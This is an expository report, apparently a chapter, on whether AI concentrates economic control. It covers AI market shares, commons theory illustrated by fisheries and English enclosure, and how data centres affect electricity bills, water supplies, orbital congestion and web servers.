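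Business customers have switched between developers quickly. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had 50 per cent of enterprise use through programming interfaces, and Anthropic had 12 per cent. (A programming interface lets a company's own software send requests to a model.) By late 2025, Menlo put Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 per cent and Google at 21 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so readers should treat its figures with some caution. Even so, OpenAI's loss of nearly half its share in two years shows that it did not have a secure monopoly.

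Those three shares add up to 88 per cent and give an index of at least 2,770, which is well above the American threshold for high concentration. Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for July 2026 is well below it. The figures probably differ more because they cover different customers than because time has passed. Akimitsu used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models and so attracts people who want to switch between them. A large company with a direct contract with Anthropic may never appear in the data.

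Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter and American developers' models for 33 per cent, but their shares of spending could be very different. If the American models cost ten times as much to use on average, their developers would receive about 83 per cent of the spending. A company can therefore dominate the most profitable work while cheap models do most of the routine work. The available figures do not show whether the market for models has become more or less concentrated since 2025.

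### Do firms that use AI grow larger?

AI could also concentrate control in industries that use it but don't develop it, such as retail or banking. The best-known study, *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) by Tania Babina and colleagues, covers 2010 to 2018, before today's chatbots. It used job advertisements and CVs to measure how many AI specialists American companies employed. When a firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales typically grew by about 20 per cent more over the period. The extra growth came mainly from firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

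Successful firms can afford more specialists, so growth might lead to AI investment instead of the reverse. Babina and colleagues tested for this by using the hiring links that some firms already had with universities strong in AI research, which made it easier for those firms to recruit specialists when demand rose. The results held up. Firms that invested in AI also hired about 18 per cent more people on the same comparison, and they grew mainly by creating new products. This does not fit the prediction that AI will let large firms expand without hiring, although the AI of 2018 could do much less of their staff's work than AI can now.

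Large firms were also the first to adopt AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues analysed a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms and found that fewer than 6 per cent used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018, but that most very large firms did. Weighted by employment, adoption was just over 18 per cent. At the time, using AI generally meant hiring specialists and collecting data. A ten-person firm can now subscribe to a chatbot, so the 2018 gap is a poor guide to today's. Depth of use also matters, because a survey may count a shop that drafts its emails with AI the same way as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around it.

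Experiments with newer AI suggest that small firms can gain more than large ones. Lu Fang and colleagues (2025) studied a large online retail platform that added generative AI to seven parts of its service, including customer support and product descriptions, for randomly chosen users or products. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3 per cent, and smaller and newer sellers benefited most. The gap between sellers narrowed, but they all used AI that the platform had chosen and installed. The experiment could not show whether the platform itself took business from its competitors.

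AI's financial effects still seem modest for most companies. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37 per cent reported that AI had affected their profit. Companies' own reports are weak evidence of the size of the effect, and profit does not measure market share. But if nearly two-thirds of companies did not report such an effect, AI has probably not yet reshaped many industries.

### Would a crash help the largest firms?

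Investment in AI may turn out to be excessive. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that a crash could strengthen the largest companies, even though they have spent the most. He warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The crash of 1873 ruined more than 100 American railways and began a five-year depression, as Tiarsmith (2026) notes in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Kshirsagar in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. But that was thirty years after the 1873 crash, which did not end competition on its own. American companies built more track in the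 1880s than in any other decade, and much of the consolidation followed another crash, in 1893. Bankruptcies gave bankers such as J.P. Morgan the chance to combine lines.

The AI boom is also smaller so far than the railway boom was. Railway spending peaked at nearly 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American businesses spent 2.5 per cent of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1.2 percentage points above the normal level of 1.3 per cent before the boom. Tiarsmith cites a Brookings projection that AI construction will become a larger share of the economy than the railways were, but it would have to grow a great deal first.

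Financing supports Wheeler's argument better. Railways relied heavily on borrowed money, whereas large technology companies paid for much of their construction out of profits, at least until recently. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of these companies, argues that they can bear short-term losses that smaller firms cannot. In a crash, a cloud start-up with large debts might have to sell its data centres while Google still had cash to buy them. However, the large cloud companies would also lose revenue if AI developers could no longer pay for the computing power they rent.

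The five largest owners of compute hold 71 per cent of it. If a crash bankrupted the owners of half of the rest, and the five bought all of that half, their share would rise to 85.5 per cent. This is close to an upper limit for a crash of that size, because some of the remaining compute belongs to Chinese companies, which American firms could not easily buy, and competition authorities might block some of the sales.

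Crashes have often left something useful behind for newcomers. Kshirsagar points out that railway track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and fibre-optic cable from the 1990s later carried the modern internet. He gives AI chips a useful life of only one to three years, so a newcomer who bought them cheaply would soon be running outdated equipment. This may be too pessimistic, since older chips can still run smaller models. Data centre buildings and their electricity connections last much longer, and connections are valuable in the United States, where a new power plant typically waits about five years to join the grid. A rich company might buy a bankrupt data centre mainly for its connection and replace the chips.

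Kshirsagar also thinks cloud companies can keep more of the gains than railways could. A railway charged a farmer by weight and distance, knew little about which crops were profitable, and rarely farmed. A cloud company that sells access to AI can see which customers' products are growing and launch its own versions. He describes OpenAI as structurally dependent on Microsoft and Anthropic as tied to Amazon, but both now rent from several cloud companies, which weakens this part of his argument. Open-weight models would weaken it further, because they would remain available if their developers went bankrupt.

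### What outsiders cannot yet measure

Chip ownership is easier to estimate than the power it brings. The contracts between cloud companies and developers are mostly secret, so outsiders do not know who gets the chips first in a shortage or when an owner may cancel. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their compute between AI research, advertising and outside customers, which makes estimates of their laboratories' share uncertain. Epoch AI's ownership figures also do not show which country the chips are in, although this determines which government can seize them or switch them off.

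Concentration is even harder to measure in applications. OpenAI serves around a billion people, but many of them also use Google's AI inside a search engine or an email program. Counting users also gives equal weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone whose agent manages all her purchases. A better measure would be the share of decisions that people delegate to each company's products, and how often people reverse those decisions. Only the companies have most of the data needed.

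## What happens to a shared resource when a few users dominate it?

A boat owner who catches one fish in a thousand has little reason to worry about how his fishing affects the stock, because other people bear nearly all of the damage. A company that catches half the fish bears half the damage, so concentrated control can protect a shared resource. But it can also shut out most of the people who depended on the resource, and a dominant user can sometimes make the most money by exhausting it.

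### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the income from it, but all the herdsmen share the loss of grass. Suppose 100 herdsmen use the pasture, and one more cow earns its owner $100 but does $300 of damage. The owner's share of the damage is only $3, so he gains $97 and adds the cow. The others do the same, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought this might take centuries, because war, poaching and disease could keep the numbers of people and animals low. He saw two main remedies, private ownership and government control.

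Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin with evidence from real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and analysed those that recorded enough about the users, their rules and the state of the resource. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish and how, and the government managed none of them. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. Real neighbours can talk to each other and change the rules, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who resemble prisoners questioned in separate cells.

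Case studies refute the claim that users of a shared resource always fail to manage it, but they cannot establish how often users succeed, because the cases are not a random sample. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied to an unmanaged commons.

### Ostrom's principles under outside control

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere. The cases she studied contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what they could take, but the ones associated with success differed from place to place. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described eight broader features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share and failed ones tended to lack. In a later review of more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported her eight principles.

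The table lists the principles and the likely effect of a dominant outside institution, such as a ministry or a foreign company. The effects are inferences from the principles, not Ostrom's findings.

| Principle | Likely effect of a dominant outside institution |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Often helps, if the institution can afford patrols |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | Often harms, by applying one rule everywhere |
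| Most users can help to change the rules | Usually harms, by moving decisions to a head office |
| Monitors are users or answer to users | Usually harms, because monitors answer to their employer |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Mixed |
| Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes | Often harms, by sending users to a distant court or office |
| The government recognises users' right to make rules | Harms if the state takes over or gives the resource to a company |
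| Several layers of management for resources that belong to a larger system | Can help, if the local layer keeps real powers |

When a few users dominate a shared resource, the most serious losses are usually that the other users no longer help make the rules and that monitors no longer answer to them. Farmers on a canal know things like which fields flood, the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought planners lacked. People may also be less willing to obey rules they had no say in.

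How well someone monitors a shared resource depends on what they have to lose. A farmer who guards a canal at night protects her own supply, but a salaried inspector loses nothing when someone takes too much water and may gain from a bribe. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes engineers on Indian irrigation schemes who took bribes to supply farmers outside the original scheme. Stricter internal controls achieve little if an agency's leaders are also corrupt.

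Outside control is sometimes better than local management. A navy can keep foreign trawlers out of a fishing village's waters when the village can't do it alone. Local management can also be unfair, for example if a few families make the rules for everyone else.

### A harvest model

A simple model of a shared resource, such as a fishery or an aquifer that supplies farms and data centres, shows how the number of users affects the amount they take. Each unit anyone takes earns 120 minus the total that all users take, because a depleted resource is more expensive to harvest. If the total is 60, each unit earns 60, and the users together earn 3,600, the most they can.

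Suppose two users split this total equally, each taking 30 units and earning 1,800. If one takes 31 instead, each unit earns only 59. She then earns 31 × 59 = 1,829, and the other user earns 30 × 59 = 1,770. She gains 29, but the other user loses 30.

Users keep taking more until none of them can gain by changing their own take. If the total is H and one user takes h, another unit earns her about 120 − H but reduces her earnings on the units she already takes by h. She therefore stops when h = 120 − H. With n identical users, H is n times h, so

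H = n(120 − H), which gives H = 120·n/(n + 1).

| Users | Total taken | Earnings per unit | Total earnings | Earnings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 20 | 114.3 | 5.7 | 653 | 33 |

By this rule, n users take 2n/(n + 1) times the best total. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested a game of this kind in the laboratory. Eight players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common resource. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, and the rule predicts that they would put in 36 × 16/9 = 64. Players who could not communicate put in even more. When players could talk, they put in less and earned more, though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

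A sole controller conserves the resource in this model but keeps the whole gain. Suppose one of five users shuts out the other four and takes 60 units. Her earnings rise from 400 to 3,600, while each of the others goes from earning 400 to earning nothing. If the five instead agree to take 12 units each, the total is the same, but each earns 720. The resource is in the same condition either way, so a healthy fishery is no evidence that its management is fair. The sole controller could pay the other four 400 each and still keep 2,000, but the model does not require her to.

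A shared resource can be overused even when it has only a few users. Several governments share the mackerel in the north-east Atlantic, and they have often set their own quotas without agreeing how to divide the total. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* reports that catches exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39 per cent over 15 years. The stock has fallen below a critical threshold, and scientists recommended cutting the 2026 catch by 77 per cent.

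The model also leaves out people who do not harvest the resource. It has the same algebra as the Cournot model, in which a monopolist produces less and charges more. If one company controlled most of the world's tuna, its smaller catch would help the tuna population but could raise the price for everyone who eats tuna.

People on the coast can also have less fish to eat when a government sells a foreign fleet access to its waters, even though the government and the fleet may both profit. A study led by the conservation charity Oceana found that West African countries could benefit from fairer agreements, according to SeafoodSource's *More equitable fishing access agreements could help address malnutrition in West Africa*. U4 says that access agreements bought illicitly can harm fish stocks and the livelihoods of small-scale fishers.

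### When a sole owner exhausts the resource

The harvest model covers a single season, so its sole controller never has to choose between catching fish now and leaving them for later. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973) that an owner who has this choice may profit most by exhausting a slow-growing stock. Suppose a stock would sell for $1 million and grows by 3 per cent a year. An owner who catches only the growth earns $30,000 a year for ever. If she catches all the fish at once and invests the money at 8 per cent, she earns $80,000 a year.

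The example assumes that the last fish are as cheap to catch as the first. If they become so scarce that finding them costs more than they sell for, the owner will stop fishing before the stock is gone. Sinn (1982) noted that Clark himself had stressed that extinction is profitable only under further conditions. Sinn also examined a similar result by another economist and found that changing one assumption about harvesting reversed it.

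A sole owner is more likely to wipe out a stock that is already small. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper considered species that cannot recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. If the stock is small enough when the owner takes over, harvesting it to extinction can be the most profitable choice at any interest rate. Giving one owner control of a badly depleted resource may therefore fail to save it.

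Evidence from actual fisheries is more encouraging. In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) calculated the stock that would bring the largest long-run profit in four fisheries, weighting future profits less than present ones. In all four, this stock was larger than the one that would give the largest sustainable catch, partly because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. The four were two Pacific tuna stocks and Australia's northern tiger prawns and orange roughy (University of Washington, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). Orange roughy grow slowly and can live for more than a century, so one might have expected Clark's argument to apply to them. Four fisheries are too few to establish a rule, but they show that slow growth alone does not make extinction profitable.

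These calculations assume an owner who expects to keep control. A company with a 20 per cent chance of losing its licence each year has roughly the same reason to hurry as an owner facing an interest rate 20 percentage points higher. A state may also legally own a fishery but be unable to keep boats out. *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) divides countries rich in natural resources into "Hardin", "Ostrom" and "Clark" economies, according to how well they can enforce property rights as world prices change. A high price can make a resource worth guarding, but it also attracts more people trying to take from it.

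### Who pays for public goods?

Dominance can be an advantage when a group needs a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with one large member is more likely to provide such goods than a group of small equals. Suppose a lighthouse costs 10 and is worth 30 in all to the shipowners on a coast. An owner with half the ships gets a benefit of 15, so she will build the lighthouse alone and be 5 better off. If ten owners have equal fleets, each gets a benefit of only 3, so none will build it alone. They could split the cost and gain 2 each, but each would gain more by letting the others pay.

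Here the large owner pays the whole cost and gets half of the benefit, while the small owners get the other half without paying. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO in the 1960s, when larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

A dominant actor provides only as much of a shared good as suits her. If a large shipowner gets half the benefit of a lighthouse, a brighter lamp that costs another 10 and is worth another 18 in all is worth only 9 to her. She will not buy it, although the coast as a whole would benefit. She may also put the lighthouse where her own ships pass. Small users can sometimes provide such goods without a dominant actor. Guarding a canal is a public good for the farmers who use it, and many of the groups Ostrom studied managed to share the work.

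### Thirteen seafood companies

Fisheries offer a test of whether large users look after a resource. A keystone species has an unusually large effect on its ecosystem for its numbers. Österblom, Jouffray and colleagues (2015), in *Transnational Corporations as ‘Keystone Actors’ in Marine Ecosystems*, asked whether some companies have a similar effect on the sea. They ranked the 160 largest seafood companies by 2012 revenue, took the top 16 and removed three that only traded, processed or sold fish. They then estimated the other 13 companies' catches from annual reports, the trade press and correspondence with companies and fisheries agencies.

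The 13 companies caught or handled 9–13 million tonnes of wild fish a year, or 11–16 per cent of the world's marine catch. The estimate leaves out illegal and unreported fishing. They had 19–40 per cent of several of the largest or most valuable stocks, including Alaska pollock and skipjack tuna. They also had some part in making the rules. Three attended meetings of more than one regional fisheries organisation, as observers or in national delegations, and South Korea's Dongwon took part in six.

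These shares are far from sole control. Suppose 20 equal users fish a stock in the harvest model, and three of them, with 15 per cent of the catch, agree to act as one. The total catch falls only from 114.3 to 113.7, because the other 17 users take more. The three users' combined earnings fall from 98 to 40. If a government enforces a limit on the total catch, the others cannot expand in this way, but then it is mainly the limit that protects the stock. Under Olson's theory, too, companies that receive 15 per cent of the benefit of a healthier ocean have little reason to act alone. They would pay for a measure by themselves only if its total benefit was at least 6.7 times its cost.

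Österblom and colleagues hoped that the companies would instead lead by example, as a few large retailers had done by committing to certified fish, and invited them to try. *Scientific mobilization of keystone actors for biosphere stewardship* (Österblom, Folke and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight companies met scientists in the Maldives in 2016 and started Seafood Business for Ocean Stewardship (SeaBOS). By 2021 it had ten member companies, with about 10 per cent of the world's catch between them. In 2020 the members agreed to have no illegal fishing or modern slavery in their own operations by October 2021. When they met that month, they had not reached their joint climate goals, and allegations of illegal fishing led the chief executives to issue a statement.

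The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A decade of ocean keystone actor science* (2025) says change was slower than the scientists had expected. It reports that SeaBOS members' emissions from their own operations and purchased energy had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2018, but most companies cause more emissions through their supply chains. Members also adopted a code of conduct on antibiotics in 2024, and the Japanese companies became more open about their practices. SeaBOS's *Impact Report 2025* also reports reductions in antibiotic use and plastic waste. Neither source lists smaller catches or recovering fish stocks among the main results, although these would be the most direct evidence that large users conserve fish.

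Two founding members left SeaBOS in 2025. In March 2026 SeaBOS announced a new structure for the decade ahead, but within six months it said it would wind down because the transformation it wanted needed a different approach. The remaining companies said they would continue to cooperate.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the initiative. Henrik Österblom, for example, led the 2015 study and chairs SeaBOS's fundraising foundation. An independent assessment, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Seafood industry performance* (2026), scored 22 seafood companies on their environmental and social record. European companies averaged 27 out of 100, Asian companies 22 and North American companies 4. Only three companies reported actual progress in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and none had comprehensively assessed its effects on ecosystems and species.

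Some companies that had belonged to SeaBOS, including Mowi and Thai Union, were among the better performers. They might have done as well without it, and the scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. SeaBOS may have improved its members' practices, but there is little sign so far that its members have transformed the industry. The Stockholm Resilience Centre acknowledges critics' concern that scientists who work with powerful companies may add to those companies' power at others' expense.

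### The enclosure of the English commons

The enclosure of English common land is probably the most famous case of private owners replacing many users. In much of England, villagers farmed strips of land in large open fields and had rights to graze animals or gather fuel on the commons. Villages and manorial courts usually limited who could graze animals there and how many, whereas Hardin's pasture was open to everyone. Enclosure replaced shared rights with separate private farms. Parliament passed several thousand enclosure acts, mostly between 1750 and 1850, covering about a fifth of England. Consent was weighted by the value of each owner's land, so a few large landowners could outweigh most of the village.

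Historians disagree about how much enclosure increased output. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who saw much of it happen, thought enclosed farms were far more productive. Robert Allen argued in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) that open-field farmers had already achieved much of the growth in yields, and that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landlords through higher rents. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer used a feature of the parliamentary process to separate the effect of enclosure from the effects of other differences between parishes. They found that enclosure substantially raised crop yields and made landownership more unequal.

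This is some of the best evidence against the view that villagers managed shared land as efficiently as private owners. But crop yields do not include the milk, firewood and grazing that people got from the commons.

Historians also disagree about how much the poor lost through enclosure. People with legal rights to the common generally received some land in exchange, but they had to pay for fences and a share of the legal costs, and many with small plots sold them. People who used the common only by custom often received nothing. Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that women and children lost most, because they had done much of the grazing and gathering. Gregory Clark and Anthony Clark replied in 2001 that little common land had been freely available to the poor even before the main wave of enclosure. If so, the enclosure acts took less from the poor than many historians have thought, although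 some of the poor may have lost their access earlier. The question is hard to settle because written records seldom mention cottagers who grazed a cow without a legal right.

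## Which shared resources does the growth of AI affect?

AI developers need electricity and water to run their data centres, and they need other people's writing to train their models. Some now want to put data centres in orbit. Other people depend on the same power grids, rivers, websites and orbits. AI companies also bring benefits, such as new power plants and free answers to questions, but these often go to people other than those who bear the burden.

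### Electricity demand

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total. They multiplied the number of servers in use by the power each one draws, then added storage, networks and cooling. They expect the share to reach 11.8 per cent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent depending on their assumptions about AI chips. These figures cover ordinary websites and business software as well as AI.

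Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places. Virginia is the only American state where they use more than 20 per cent, according to Blanford, Wilson and colleagues in *Powering Intelligence*, a study from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI. They project that this share will reach 39 to 57 per cent by 2030. In Ireland, data centres' share rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 23 per cent in 2025, when urban homes used 18 per cent (Central Statistics Office, 2026).

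### How the costs reach household bills

Virginia belongs to PJM, a grid operator that serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Utilities and other companies own the power plants and wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves PJM's rules, and state regulators oversee the rates households pay.

A data centre normally pays for at least part of its own connection, but it can also raise the price of capacity. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, whether or not they run. It normally buys this capacity three years ahead, in an auction based on a forecast of demand. Plants chosen in the auction receive the same price if they are in the same area, so a little extra demand can make all the capacity there more expensive.

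PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at peak times, that is a rise from about $21 to $197 a year. The latest auction, for 2028–29, reached a temporary price cap of $325.

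PJM's independent market monitor calculated that large new users, most of them data centres, raised the cost of the 2026–27 capacity auction by 82.1 per cent but the amount of capacity by only 0.7 per cent. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that most of the recent increase in capacity revenue went to the owners of existing plants. A data centre can open within two or three years, while a new gas plant may wait longer than that for permits and turbines.

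The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). PJM cautions that auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers have their own plants or separate contracts (BTW Media). The consultancy E3 attributes about half of the first price jump to growing demand and the rest to plant closures, rule changes and other supply problems. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that errors in PJM's modelling cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. These explanations are partly compatible, because a price spike may require both high demand and a badly designed auction.

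### The Maryland dispute

A separate dispute arose in 2026 over who should pay for long-distance power lines. PJM charges half the cost of its highest-voltage projects to areas in proportion to their total demand, and the other half according to where it predicts the power will flow. An area can therefore pay for lines that PJM needs mainly because of data centres elsewhere.

On 7 May, Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel (OPC), asked FERC to change these rules. *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* puts the extra cost to Maryland customers at $1.6 billion over ten years, for projects driven mainly by data centres in other states. Households would pay $823 million of this, an average of about $345 each, or a little under $3 a month. Companies that build the lines can profit even if the expected data centres never open, because existing customers bear most of the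 risk.

In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued an order on large electricity users. Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, said the order had the same aim as Maryland's complaint about data centre grid costs but did not directly address the big regional power lines (Inside Climate News, *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*). In July, the office and other states' advocates asked FERC to expand the order (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*). A Maryland household has little other recourse, because it cannot choose a different grid and has no vote in Virginia, where many of the data centres are.

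Virginia can at least change how it divides electricity costs among its own customers. Its regulator allowed the utility Dominion to raise a typical monthly bill of $149.92 by $11.24 in 2026 and a further $2.36 in 2027, according to Cardinal News. The same decision created a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts and use power steadily. From January 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, even if they use less (Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*). Another proposal, to shift costs between customer classes, would save a typical household about $5.52 a month in 2027, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026).

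### Do data centres always raise bills?

New users can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours without requiring new wires, this falls to 8.3 cents.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that this effect outweighed the others between 2015 and 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. They instead used differences in data centre growth associated with the length of highway each state received in a 1947 federal plan. They argue that, after allowing for population and GDP, the plan should affect electricity prices only through data centre growth. They estimate that data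 centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6 per cent.

The highway plan predicts data centre growth only weakly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The data also end before the big jump in PJM's capacity price reached customers in 2025, and Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse the result. A New Jersey study estimated that a nearby data centre added about $0.90 a month to bills, but the estimate was not statistically significant (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). That study compared neighbourhoods, so it would miss a price rise that affects the whole region.

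*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data-centre projects they had announced. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or $16.40 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of this increase would come from higher wholesale prices, so making data centres pay for wires would leave most of it in place. If companies could also build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents.

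Such plants are the main benefit that AI investment could bring to the grid. About a third of planned data centres would have their own power supply, mostly from gas, according to research in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. This reduces demand on other plants but does not give households a new supply. Data centres also pay local taxes, which can bring a Virginia county substantial revenue without benefiting households in Maryland.

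In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. PJM's market monitor says they cannot under PJM's present rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to bring their own power plants or buy capacity separately. PJM proposed an extra auction to fill its shortfall, but said success depended on states protecting their customers (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its main December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

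### Water is mainly a local problem

US data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and the power plants that supplied them consumed another 211 billion. Together they accounted for less than 1 per cent of national water consumption, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). Water counts as consumed here if it evaporates or is otherwise lost to the local supply.

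Data centres that use a small share of a country's water can still use a large share of a town's. A 150-megawatt data centre could consume about 340,000 gallons of water a day (EPRI), roughly what 4,000 Americans use at home. That would equal about 0.4% of household use in a city of a million, but half in a town of 8,000. Demand may also peak in hot weather, when rivers are low. Companies can use cooling systems that need less water, but these often need more electricity.

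Ownership of water varies, and in much of the western United States the earliest user has priority in a drought. A data centre often buys from the city instead, so residents rely on their council to get a good deal. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Google also agreed to pay for major improvements to the water system, so residents got something from the deal. But they could not judge whether it was a good one until the city released the figures for Google's water use, which it had gone to court to keep secret from a newspaper.

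### Low Earth orbit and radio spectrum

Nobody owns an orbit, but a satellite operator needs permission to use radio frequencies. The operator applies to a national regulator, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States, and a government files the operator's plan with the International Telecommunication Union. Priority generally depends on the date of filing, so later operators have to coordinate with earlier ones. To keep its rights, an operator must start using the frequencies within seven years. From the end of that period, it has two years to launch 10 per cent of its satellites, five to launch half and seven to launch them all.

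Filing costs far less than launching, so governments file plans for many satellites that may never exist. Researchers counted more than a million satellites in filings between 2017 and 2022, and China filed for nearly 200,000 in December 2025. The deadlines limit this hoarding, but they also favour companies that can afford to launch quickly. At the end of 2025 SpaceX operated more than 9,000 of the roughly 14,000 active satellites, almost all for its Starlink internet service. A rich company can also buy spectrum rights from another company. In September 2025 SpaceX agreed to pay about $17 billion for some of those held by the American company EchoStar.

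Congestion can last longer in orbit than in the radio spectrum. Two satellites using the same frequency can interfere with each other, but the interference ends when one stops transmitting. Debris from a collision can stay in orbit for years, or for centuries at higher altitudes.

The risk of collision grows faster than the number of satellites. Ten thousand satellites form about 50 million pairs that could collide, and 20,000 form about 200 million. If the satellites moved at random through the same region, doubling their number would quadruple the dangerous encounters. Operators prevent most collisions by steering, which uses fuel and staff time. SpaceX reported about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. The number is high partly because SpaceX moves its satellites at a lower risk of collision than most operators do.

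Each new satellite places some of this burden on other operators, as an extra boat does in a fishery. Because SpaceX has most of the satellites, it has more reason than a small operator to avoid crowding, but about a third of the burden still falls on others. It also has no financial reason to consider the harm to astronomers. A 2025 study in *Nature* estimated that 560,000 satellites in orbit would leave trails in about 40 per cent of the Hubble telescope's images.

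Orbital data centres could greatly increase the number of satellites in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites for AI computing. Google plans to test two prototypes in 2027, and the start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive almost constant sunlight, and the computers need no land, river water or grid connection. But the computers can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and launches are still expensive. Google's researchers think launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, which they consider possible by the mid-2030s.

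A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, more than Starlink's fleet at the end of 2025. Moving computing into orbit could spare households in Maryland some costs, but that many satellites could create problems for astronomers and satellite operators worldwide.

Starlink had more than 9 million customers at the end of 2025, many in places with no other fast connection. Some people harmed by orbital congestion also use the service, but an astronomer or a rival operator receives no compensation. They can object to the FCC, which operates under American law. If one satellite damages another in space, an international convention makes the launching state liable only if it was at fault. The convention doesn't cover the everyday cost of avoiding collisions.

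### How AI uses public knowledge

AI developers train their models on text from millions of websites. Programs called crawlers collect this text by copying web pages automatically. Many developers have used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages. Wikipedia is especially useful because it is well organised, covers many languages and has a licence that lets anyone reuse its text under certain conditions. Chatbots also fetch pages when they answer questions, so the same crawler may visit a site repeatedly.

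Copying web pages for AI uses scarce server capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots caused 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of page views. People tend to read the same popular articles, which Wikimedia can store close to readers, whereas bots also request obscure ones, which cost more to serve.

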